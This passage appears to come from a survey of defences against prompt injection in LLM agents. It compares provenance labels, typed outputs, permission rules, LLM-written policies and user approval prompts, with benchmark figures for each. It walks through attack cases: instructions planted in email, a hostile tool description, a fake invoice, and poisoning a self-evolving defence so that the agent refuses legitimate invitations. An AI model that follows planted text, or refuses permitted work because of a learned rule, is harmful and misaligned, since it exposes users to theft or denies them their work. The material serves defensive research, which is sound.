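Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no protection. FIDES with its policy checks switched off reduced this to 21 by hiding the data, but the planner could still open a variable, read the planted text and follow it. No attack succeeded with the checks on.

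The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, but it completes 34 points fewer than an agent with no protection. Their introduction gives the loss from hiding data, with the policy checks switched off, as only 6.3%. Their GPT-4o results show a loss of 23.7 points for the same comparison. The smaller figure may come from a stronger model.

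The count of zero attacks also excludes three successes that AgentDojo recorded against FIDES with the checks on, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspection. One of their reasons for discounting a success in these tests was that the attack had only changed some text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything, so a false summary would not count as a successful attack.

### Letting only numbers and choices through

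Some tasks require the planner to know something about the untrusted text. An agent can't fix a bug, for instance, if it learns nothing from the bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a model without tools reads the text and reports to the acting model using only restricted types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can express an instruction that the developer hasn't already written. The design also limits how many values one report can contain, so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

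They built three agents this way. The first shops online. Its reading model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the acting model receives the median of each score. The second agent arranges meetings by email, and its acting model receives only a list of time slots. The third fixes bugs. Its reading model outputs a bug category, the numbers of the suspicious files and the line numbers within them.

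| Agent | Test | Model | Attack success, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 requests | GPT-4o | 31.7% to 0% | 21.8% to 22.4% |
| Meetings | 100 pairs of people | GPT-4o | 63.0% to 0% | 90.0% to 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 real bugs | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% to 0% | 68.3% to 45.0% |

The first two agents performed no worse, presumably because scores and time slots contain most of the information those tasks require. The bug fixer lost a third of its successes, falling from 68% to 45% with GPT-5.2. Jacob and colleagues explain that the wording of a report often helps to locate the fault, and note that 45% is still close to what Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved without any protection. That comparison may not reassure users who could run GPT-5.2 unprotected.

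The bug fixer also takes more computation to run, because it explores the code five times instead of once. One agent studies the report, another explores the code three times to propose three plans, a judge compares the plans, and a final agent makes the repair. Jacob and colleagues call their method's overhead "non-negligible", and they needed considerable testing to find a suitable set of data types for the bug fixer.

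FIDES labels can also record the type of the data as well as its origin. A policy could then accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted email, because the answer carries only one bit, but reject a sentence from the same email. The version Costa and colleagues tested did not include this feature.

### Conflux and the permissions of everyone involved

A designer of CaMeL or FIDES has to decide what untrusted data may influence. Conflux bases this decision on permissions that an organisation already maintains. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call any person or agent who can write information a "principal". Their rule allows an action only if every principal who influenced it has permission to perform it.

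In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from a report by Ben. Ava and Ben have both influenced the update, so both need permission to change the record. If a stranger without that permission wrote the report, the agent can't make the update, and no software has to check whether the report contains an attack. Each additional author can only reduce the set of actions the agent is allowed to take.

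Under this rule, once the email assistant had read a stranger's message, it could do only what that stranger may do in the company's systems, which is probably nothing. To avoid this, the designers suggest that an agent finish a sensitive action before it reads the outside document, or read the document in a separate branch whose contents don't reach the action. Neither approach works if the action itself needs the stranger's data.

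Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule prevents anyone from using the agent to exceed his own permissions, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every relevant action passes through the check.
2. The system records everyone who influenced the action.
3. The software applies the rule as written.
4. The action that runs is the one the software checked, under permissions that are still current.
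5. The list of influences is known and isn't empty.

They regard the second as the most open to dispute. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the list omits the attacker. They also describe a compromised mail gateway that delivers one genuine message and withholds another that contradicts it. The record correctly names the author of the delivered message, but the attacker has influenced the agent by choosing what it saw.

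The proof excludes messages, which Conflux handles with separate rules on visibility and consent. This exclusion matters for an assistant that mainly sends email. The proof also covers only the kind of action, so permission to make a payment doesn't imply that the amount or the recipient is safe.

The evidence so far comes mostly from small formal models. One test used 351 artificial cases, and no language model, to compare three ways of recording influence. Checking only the person who made the request let all 48 vulnerable cases go wrong. Checking everyone who might have written the data prevented all 48 failures but also blocked 35 of the 208 legitimate tasks. Checking only those who had actually contributed prevented all 48 failures and blocked no legitimate tasks. Accurate records therefore improve usefulness as well as safety. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran AgentDojo tasks,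 but the agents only read data, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that these runs do not measure how well the defence works.

### Data flow control

Labels usually apply to a whole message or field. A database can be more precise by tracking which records contributed to each result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses this tracking to enforce rules on how an agent may combine data. For a tax agent, one rule might require every expense to come from a real receipt, and another might limit the deduction for a meal to half its cost. The agent may be allowed to read the receipts, so ordinary access rules wouldn't catch a violation.

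The software adds the rules to each database query before the query runs. Recording the complete history of every result can slow a database enormously, but this method added almost no delay on five database systems. It covers only single queries, but an agent's work usually involves many steps.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents. The system stores the user's request and the input and output of every tool in database tables, and treats each new tool call as a proposed entry that must satisfy the rules. In one task, the user wants to reorder a shirt. During checkout, the agent opens her email to get a verification code, and another email contains an instruction to buy a different product. The rule requires the product in the basket to match the shirt in her order history, so the software blocks the purchase of the other product.

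It then tells the agent which rule it broke and where a valid value can come from. Much of the system's usefulness comes from this feedback. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks based on AgentDojo, all versions of the system reduced attack success to about zero. The version that stopped at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2% compared with no defence, and the version that gave a generic warning lowered it by 10.5%. The version that gave the specific explanation raised it by 6.5%, because an agent that had begun to follow planted text could return to the user's task.

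With the open model Qwen3 235B, the full system completed 61% of AgentDyn's tasks, and no attack succeeded. Summers and colleagues compared it with nine other defences. Six, including CaMeL and Progent, stopped most attacks but completed few tasks. The other three completed many tasks but let many attacks through. CaMeL's low completion rate contrasts with its reported results on AgentDojo. AgentDyn's tasks change as the agent works, which makes them hard to complete with a plan written in advance. The designers of a rival system also ran this comparison, and they used only one model.

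Across four test sets and five open models, data flow control reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. It usually increased task success too, though Kimi K2.5 completed fewer AgentDojo tasks because some policies were too strict. A language model wrote most of the policies, and the researchers checked them by hand against each test's requirements.

The zero on AgentDyn depends on a language model as well as on deterministic rules. Some of its attacks put the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so a rule can't block them by requiring a trustworthy source. For these attacks, a language model checks whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent. The software always runs this check, but the result depends on how the model judges text the attacker wrote, and Summers and colleagues used one standard attack rather than an adaptive one.

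### What a hostile document can still change

If the labels, policies and software are all correct, the five designs guarantee different things:

| System | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps, and values go only where policies allow | A false value in an allowed place |
| FIDES | Every call satisfies the policies, and secrets aren't copied directly to unauthorised readers | Information revealed by the choice of actions, and false replies |
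| Type-directed separation | No free text from a stranger reaches the model that acts | Misleading numbers and choices |
| Conflux | Nobody can use the agent to take an action he couldn't take himself | Messages, and harmful use of permissions he already has |
| Data flow control | An action runs only if it and the data behind it satisfy the policy | Anything the policy permits, and errors by a model that a policy consults |

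Even though a number can't contain an instruction, an attacker can still make it wrong. For example, a hostile review can make the shopping agent's reading model report a score of 0 for a good product. Using the median limits the effect, because one false 0 alongside nine accurate scores of 8 leaves the median at 8. An attacker who can post about half of the reviews could still move it. A false bug report could likewise direct the bug fixer to a working password check and describe its logic as faulty. The agent would read the genuine code but start from the attacker's diagnosis.

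Untrusted text can also influence which of the actions allowed by a plan is taken. Costa and colleagues suggest that a model could read an email and choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the message. A choice among three options carries too little information to contain an injected command, but the wrong choice can still do a lot of harm. If a plan relies on a model to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, a single false "yes" can cost thousands of dollars.

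The same branches can leak information in the other direction. Suppose a plan sends an outside supplier a standard message only if the user's private mail shows that the board has approved a purchase. The message contains nothing secret, so it satisfies explicit secrecy, but the supplier learns of the approval when the message arrives. Noninterference would prevent this leak, but it would also forbid the conditional message that the user requested.

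None of these tests covers false text sent to the user. FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the second model produce an empty summary, and note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision to act. That policy would stop the empty summary from going out, but it would also block every other summary of a stranger's mail. Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from their threat model because it doesn't change the agent's task. That is a reasonable definition of prompt injection, but it doesn't reduce the loss to a user who acts on a false summary.

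### Wrong labels

Attackers can't change a data label by rewording their messages, just as they can't change SEAgent's tool labels that way. They have to look for data that is already mislabeled, and the policy will accept that data every time.

The tests of FIDES avoided this problem. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. Administrators in a real company can't do this, because they don't know which fields future attacks will use. Some fields are fairly easy to label, because mail servers can authenticate a sender's address and a computer generates its own timestamps. Others seem safe even though an attacker can control them. In one banking task, the user asked for her password to be changed if a recent payment looked suspicious. FIDES treated the payment amounts as trusted, even though anyone who can send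 her money can choose the amount. It then changed her password because a large payment looked suspicious.

The threat model for FIDES also treats the user's messages as trusted. In Anthropic's internal exercise, a researcher persuaded a colleague to paste in a prompt that sent out cloud access keys. A system like FIDES would label that prompt as trusted, and CaMeL would write a plan to carry it out. A check on who may read the keys could still block the transfer, unless the designer had waived it for requests from the user.

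Wrong labels and hijacked models mostly have separate causes, which is a reason to combine labels with learned defences. This does not hold if a model assigns the labels by reading the documents.

### Tasks that follow a stranger's instructions

In the earlier example, the user asked an agent to do whatever Alice's email listed under "TODOs for the week". CaMeL's planner couldn't write a program from that request alone, because the request doesn't specify the tasks. FIDES could open the email, but would then lose access to the tools that Alice's tasks require.

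AgentDojo contains many such tasks, including many of its banking tasks, which ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues say FIDES is right to block the transactions that would follow. In response to the loss of function, they point partly to better models. OpenAI's o1 handled hidden variables better than GPT-4o and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

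Better models can't complete every task under these policies. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the agent's next step depends on what it reads. In 90% of the travel tasks it doesn't, which leaves much room for better models to improve. In banking the share is only about 56%, and FIDES already completed about 53% of the tasks with GPT-4o. Even a perfect model could add little more there unless the policies allowed an exception.

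A second request in the same conversation causes a similar difficulty. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue and then to summarise it. Clearing the agent's memory between the two requests is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its memory, software has to extend the agent's permissions while the model's context still contains a stranger's text.

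Each possible exception restores part of the danger. The user could mark Alice as trusted, which works until someone takes over Alice's account. The developer could list a few tasks that Alice may choose from, which would exclude any request the developer hadn't foreseen. Or the agent could show the user Alice's instructions and ask which ones to carry out, but then the protection depends on how carefully the user reads them.

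## Permission policies that a language model writes for each task

The designs that track where data came from all enforce policies. An administrator can write these policies by hand for an agent with a few fixed tasks. But an assistant that accepts any request needs a different policy for each request, so several research teams have a language model write it.

### The limits of hand-written rules

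Whether an action is safe often depends on why the agent is doing it. Deleting emails is right if the user asked the assistant to clear out junk and wrong if she asked for a summary, so a fixed rule on deletion will be wrong for one of these requests. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that policies have to become more specific as an agent takes on more kinds of work. Ideally, a personal security expert would write a policy for every request, but that is impractical. Asking users to confirm every action also works poorly, because they get tired and approve too much. Tsai and Bagdasarian therefore settle for a language model as the next best author.

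Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the idea with an agent that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to handle files and email on a Linux computer. The agent attempted 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing the user a list of them. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee.

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
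|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, blocks every change | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| Written by a model for each task | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise her mail. The strict fixed rule blocked the forwarding, but it also kept the agent from completing any of the 20 tasks, because they all involved changing something. The generated policies blocked the forwarding in all but one task, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in her urgent emails. This was a small, early test with invented tasks and one planted email.

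### From a request to a policy

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes a permission policy for each user request. The model receives the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, some example policies and any background facts that the developer trusts. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may use it, what conditions its arguments must meet, and a human-readable reason. The policy stays fixed for the whole task. Ordinary software checks every command against the policy and returns the written reason when it refuses one, so that the agent can try something else.

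In the tested version, the trusted facts were usernames, email addresses and categories, the date and time, and the names of files and folders. The policy writer never received the text of emails or files. The agent read that text, so instructions planted in it could hijack the agent but couldn't directly influence which permissions the policy writer granted.

In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The generated policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending if the sender's name contains "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The policy's written explanation says the recipient must be on the company's list of users. But the rule would accept a company address that isn't on the list, or an outside address with "@work.com" somewhere in the middle. The software would enforce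 the rule exactly as written, even though it doesn't match the explanation. Conseca relies on experts to catch such differences.

### Certain enforcement and uncertain authorship

To the chance of a hijack, h, and the chance of a flaw in the enforcement, q, generated policies add another, w, that the policy permits a goal it should have blocked. The attacker's chance of reaching that goal becomes

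h × (w + (1 − w) × q)

With h at 5% and q at 1%, his chance is 0.05% if the policy is correct. If the writer makes this mistake for one request in ten, his chance rises to about 0.55%, eleven times as much. Flawless enforcement would then lower it only to 0.5%, because most of the risk comes from mistakes in writing the policy.

Like q, w has to be measured among cases where the agent is already hijacked. If the same text tends to fool both models, w might be 80%, and the attacker's chance of success would be about 4%, so the layer would add almost no protection.

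In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of who writes a policy separately from the effect of enforcing it. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it one word at a time. CoDA applies the policy at each refinement, so the finished tool call can't name a forbidden tool or recipient. They compared two sets of policies for the tasks in AgentDojo. For one set, people checked and revised a model's drafts over several rounds. For the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a policy for every task in a single attempt. These three models saw the user's request, the tool descriptions and the kinds of rule available, but no tool outputs.

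The attacker could try up to 100 texts for each scenario and improve them using the results. With the checked policies, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four settings. With the generated policies, none succeeded in three settings for the main agent, but some did in banking:

| Protection in the banking tasks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 54.2% |
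| Policies checked by people | 0% | 44.4% |
| Policies from GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Policies from Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| Policies from Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |
| A guard model instead of a policy | 6.3% | 56.3% |

The generated policies stopped most attacks and interfered little with the agent's work. But in this setting a guard model, which is a learned defence, let through fewer attacks than any of the policies, so deterministic enforcement didn't make up for their weaknesses.

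A likely explanation is CoDA's rule on payment recipients, which permits only accounts that the user's request names, sometimes with help from existing account records. If neither source supplies an account, the rule switches off and the agent can pay anyone. The people who revised the other policies may have compensated by removing the payment tool from more tasks, which would also help explain those policies' lower completion rate. They sometimes also used results from development tests, so Cardei and colleagues treat the checked policies as an upper limit on quality, not as something a company could produce for every request.

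A generated policy took between five and nine seconds on average and cost between about one and four cents.

### Policies that change during a task

Conseca's fixed policy can't permit an action that becomes necessary only after the agent has read something. Progent's rules on tool calls can change during a task, and a language model can write them. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, it decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result. If so, it reads the result, which may contain planted text, and proposes a new policy.

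A deterministic program then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows. The proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that P already allows every call that P′ allows. To test this, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it only replaces one permitted recipient with another. The approver can be a person, a rule for each tool, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion.

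If planted text misleads the model that writes the policy, the model therefore can't add a permission unnoticed, but it can still remove a useful one. For example, if the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, the planted text might lead the model to allow messages only to the attacker. The agent would gain no new permissions, but it could no longer send the message the user wanted.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They set the approver to accept every expansion of the policy, to represent a careless user. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent, 2.5% with the first policy alone and 1.0% with updates. The updates presumably helped because narrowing the policy removed more opportunities for attack than expanding it created. On ASB, a second collection of attacks, the full system reduced the success rate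 from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These results don't show that automatic approval is safe. AgentDojo's standard attacks target the agent, but an attacker who knew about Progent would also try to fool the model that proposes policy updates. If that worked, the solver would correctly detect that the update expanded the agent's permissions, and the careless approver would accept it. Approval needn't be a large burden, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo required it.

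### Failures shared by the writer and the agent

When a model writes the policy, enforcement can fail together with the agent, which is one of the dependencies the formula has to allow for. This happens most directly when planted text reaches the policy writer. Progent's policy writer is exposed to such text by design when it proposes updates. Conseca's reads only context that the developer has marked as trusted, so Cardei and colleagues overstate the case when they describe it as exposed to injected text. But an attacker may control some of that trusted context. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. A file name can too, and a stranger may have chosen it if the user saved an attachment.

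A hostile tool description could fool both the agent and the model that writes its policy. Conseca, Progent and CoDA all give the policy writer the tool descriptions that the agent relies on. Suppose a company installs a messaging tool from an outside supplier, and an attacker has written in its description that every message must be copied to a compliance address, which the attacker controls. The agent might add that address to its messages, and the policy writer might permit it for the same reason. Progent's and CoDA's tests cover attacks through the data that tools return, so the low attack success rates in those tests don't apply to this case.

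Those two failures need an attacker, but an ambiguous request can cause a failure without one. If the user writes "tell the team about the delay", the agent might choose a mailing list that includes outside contractors, and the policy writer might interpret "the team" the same way and allow the message. Using one model for both jobs, as in the Progent test, seems likely to make this more common.

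There is no direct evidence on whether the policy writer and the agent misread the same requests. Researchers would have to record, for each request, whether the writer misread it and whether the agent did, but the main results for Conseca, Progent and CoDA count completed tasks and successful attacks instead. Yang found that models acting as judges tended to miss the same dangerous actions, even when the models came from different vendors, which is a reason to expect some overlap between the writer's and the agent's misreadings. The similar banking results for CoDA's three policy writers are weaker evidence, because the recipient rule may have caused most of the failures whichever model wrote the policy.

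The policy writer may also interpret the request correctly and still write a valid rule that permits too much. This error can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes a hijacked agent that predicts what Conseca's policy will allow and combines permitted steps into something harmful. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge part of this problem, noting that Conseca checks each action separately, so a policy that permits one email would also permit enough to flood an inbox.

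### Errors in generated access rules

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured how often a model makes mistakes when it translates plain English into enforceable rules. They used 372 statements about who may do what, like "nurses are allowed to read prescriptions". In the simpler of their two methods, they asked the model in a single prompt to write a rule in Rego, a widely used policy language.

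The structured method split each text into separate statements and picked out the decision, person, action, resource, condition and purpose. It compared these with a list of the organisation's terms, had the same model write the rule, and then tested and repaired it. A rule counted as correct only if it compiled, passed an automatic style check, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

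| Measure | Single prompt | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that passed every check | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Prohibitions written correctly | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Ownership conditions included | 40% | 100% |
| Status conditions included | 55.6% | 100% |

With the single prompt, the model got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong and omitted the condition from 60% of ownership rules and 44% of status rules. A typical error changed "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. The resulting rule compiles and looks reasonable, but it gives every nurse access.

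If a policy refuses everything it doesn't mention, omitting a condition is worse than omitting a prohibition. An action is still refused without its prohibition unless another rule allows it, but a permission that lacks a condition allows more than it should. The overall failure rate also includes harmless failures, such as poor style or failure to write any rule.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy claim that their method reduced these errors to zero, but by their own figures it still got one prohibition in eight wrong. The percentages for prohibitions, ownership and status could come from as few as eight, five and nine statements respectively, so the true rates could be quite different. The gain from structure is still large, but the statements they used were more explicit than most requests to an assistant. "Sort out my mail" doesn't specify a resource, a condition or a prohibition, so the policy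 writer has to guess all three.

### Rules learned from an attack

Some defences write rules after an attack instead of before a task. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) has a model examine what the agent did. If the model judges the behaviour harmful, it writes a rule that SED can retrieve in later tasks. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker can use this process to make an agent refuse legitimate work.

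The agent followed a planted instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel, and SED correctly judged this harmful. But SED tended to learn that membership changes are themselves dangerous, when it should have learned to ignore membership changes that come from untrusted text.

Noor and Jiang then gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people, and repeated the experiment ten times. With SED's ordinary memory, the agent completed all 50 requests. After one successful attack, it completed 18 (36%) and refused at least one request in every repetition. In a second batch it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agent did no worse on unrelated tasks. The original attack failed in all 60 later attempts, so an administrator who tested only security would have concluded that the defence was working.

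Here the agent's failure directly causes the rule writer's failure. The main tests used a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not follow the planted instruction, so SED had no harmful behaviour to learn from. A low h therefore protects against this attack. SED also learned restrictive rules without any attacker when its judge misclassified legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful.

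Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. One shows the rule writer a similar legitimate action alongside the attack. The other tests each proposed rule before storing it. The test checks whether the rule depends on who made the request and whether it would block eight invented legitimate requests. If the rule is too broad, the writer gets up to two chances to narrow it. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already specific enough, the writer narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. Both remedies substantially reduced the wrongful refusals but didn't end them.

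Five attempts to weaken the defence failed, including one to insert the attacker's instruction into a learned rule. The practical danger with SED was lost work rather than a new way to steal data. But users who lose enough work may switch a defence off, which would also help an attacker.

### Checks before a policy takes effect

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a policy from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written rules. The policy is in Cedar, a language that AWS designed for permissions. A deterministic critic checks it for syntax errors, unknown tools, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether it matches the meaning of the original text. Both critics send problems back to Gemini 3 Pro. The policy covers everything the agent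 does, not just one request.

Researchers took recordings of an agent that handles medical records and replayed them through a policy generated from 88 written rules. The policy covered more of these rules than the 23 that an earlier team had coded by hand. It would have stopped 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

That last result could mean that the policy is thorough or unusable, since a rule against all changes would score 100%. Part of the explanation is that the recorded agents hadn't worked under the new policy. Two of the rules they broke most often required them to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing, which they might have done if they had known the rules. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not completed work, and they warn that developers may disable a policy that is too narrow.

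The deterministic critic can show that a policy is consistent, but not that it expresses what its human author meant. The model critic judges that, but it comes from the same maker as the policy writer and may misread the author in the same ways.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, do more of the checking before deployment. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, recordings of normal work and known attacks. Administrators set safety requirements in advance, and a solver searches for a situation in which the rules would violate one of them. In symbols, it looks for a situation r and a verdict v such that

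Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here Domain(r) means that the situation r is possible, P(r, v) that the policy gives it the verdict v, and ¬A(r, v) that this verdict breaks the requirement. For example, a requirement might forbid sending content from an untrusted source. If a draft rule allows all messages to approved addresses, the solver will find a case where untrusted content goes to an approved address, and the model then revises the rule. When the solver finds no more counterexamples, administrators confirm the rules and the system freezes them, so an attack during later work can't rewrite them as it did in SED.

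The proof covers only the stated requirements and the facts that the system records, and it assumes that those facts are correct. Software records most of the facts while the agent works, but a language model decides some that depend on meaning, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If an attacker fools that model, the system applies a correct rule to a false fact. ActGov also treats tool descriptions as trustworthy, so it doesn't claim to stop attacks that use hostile descriptions.

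Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that ActGov reduced attack success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn while preserving the agent's ability to complete tasks. Because ActGov learns partly from known attacks, it may work less well against unfamiliar ones.

### Fixed outer limits and human review

An organisation can also set outer limits by hand. With Progent's generic policies, a ban on payments above $500 holds even if an attacker completely controls the policy writer, so w is zero for the goal of making such a payment. ActGov has similar rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out in response to instructions in untrusted text.

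Under the procedure that Shi and colleagues describe, the fixed policy is certain to block only the actions it explicitly forbids, because the generated policy decides any call that the fixed rules don't mention. This is a weaker guarantee than the one they state, that the agent can never do more than the fixed policy allows. An administrator who lists what is allowed, and expects Progent to refuse everything else, would get less protection than she intended. A fixed permission also overrides a stricter generated policy. In the AgentDojo test, for example, the fixed rules allowed read-only tools that Shi and colleagues considered non-sensitive, so the policy generated for a task couldn't block them.

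Outer limits have the same weakness as other hand-written rules because they must suit every task. For example, a $500 cap also blocks a legitimate $600 payment.

Human review of the generated policy is a more flexible check. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that developers could show users the policy and its reasons before the task starts. CoDA's checked policies are the best evidence that this can work, but researchers who knew the system revised them over several rounds. An ordinary user would probably read only the reason, which can be sensible even when the rule is too broad, as in the example of Alice's urgent emails.

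### Paying the invoices in an inbox

Suppose the user tells the email assistant to "pay the invoices in my inbox". The inbox contains three. One is for $420 from a paper supplier she has used for years. The second is for $300 from a plumber she hired last week. The third is from an attacker who imitates the paper supplier, asks for $450 and gives a new bank account.

The attacker's invoice is a false document of the kind the user asked the assistant to act on, and it contains no instructions for the assistant. A model that resisted every planted instruction might therefore still pay it. The attacker's chance of success isn't h, and lowering h may not help.

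A policy writer that sees only her request can tell that the assistant must read mail and send payments. It can't tell whom to pay or how much. The possible policies have these results:

| Policy | Paper supplier | Plumber | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts named in the request | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Pay any account | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Pay any account, up to $500 | Paid | Paid | Paid |
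| Pay only accounts in her supplier records | Paid | Refused | Refused |

None of these policies allows payments to both honest suppliers while blocking payment to the attacker. The plumber's account number appears only in his email, and the policy writer has no more reason to trust that email than the attacker's. Tsai and Bagdasarian list this as a fundamental limitation of Conseca. Hiding untrusted text from the policy writer protects the policy, but the writer can't foresee actions that depend on that text.

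A request that names the payee is much easier. In one of CoDA's banking tasks, the user asks for a refund to an account number she gives. Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that let the agent look up recent transactions and send money only to that account. A hijacked agent couldn't pay anyone else, though it might send too much, because the rule doesn't limit the amount. For the invoices, the same recipient rule would apply only if trusted account records supplied a payee. Without one, the agent could pay all three.

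Progent would start by letting the assistant read the mail. Its policy writer might then propose permission to pay the three accounts. The solver would correctly mark this as an expansion of the assistant's permissions, but it has no information about whether each invoice is genuine. Automatically approving every expansion would pay the attacker, while rejecting them all would block the genuine payments too. If the user decides, she has to notice that the paper supplier's account has changed.

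The policy in the last row of the table depends on where the account number comes from. The data flow control that Summers and colleagues tested can enforce such rules. For the invoices, a rule could require the account number to come from the supplier's existing record and the amount to match an order the user had placed. The assistant could still learn from the email that a payment is due, but it couldn't take the account number from the email.

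The rule is only as secure as the company's supplier records. If a clerk updates bank details whenever someone requests a change by email, the attacker can send the clerk his new account number before sending the invoice, and the rule will approve the payment.

The plumber still has no record. The user can phone him on a number she already has, confirm the account and type it in. The assistant can then pay him, but she has to do the checking herself.

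## When a person or a classifier grants permission

To pay the plumber safely, the user had to phone him and type in his account number. Most products require less of the user. When a rule blocks an action, the software often asks whether to allow it anyway. The rule then stops an attacker only if the person or classifier answering denies permission. For example, Cursor asks when a command needs to leave its sandbox, and Claude Code's proxy may ask about a host that isn't on its list.

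A mistaken yes has the same effect as a mistake in a generated policy, so a, the chance that the approver says yes to a hijacked agent's request, replaces w in the earlier formula:

h × (a + (1 − a) × q)

If h is 5% and q is 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 0.05% when the approver always refuses and 5% when the approver always agrees, the same as with no rule.

### How often people say yes

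Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users are willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment to find out how people respond to a dangerous request. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

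If users treated a hijacked agent's requests the same way, *a* would be about 86% and the attacker's chance 4.3%, so asking the user would cancel most of the rule's benefit. However, the testers did not have their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone at work, and Anthropic ran the study to support replacing these prompts with its own product.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% reported often approving at least one of seven types of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were about as likely to report this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference too small to be reliable). Developers who were aware of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to report it than those who weren't (70% against 43%), and the difference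 remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents.

Habituation also seems to affect the review of finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. Between the first and second half of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Better code from the agents could also explain these changes, but Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the code had improved.

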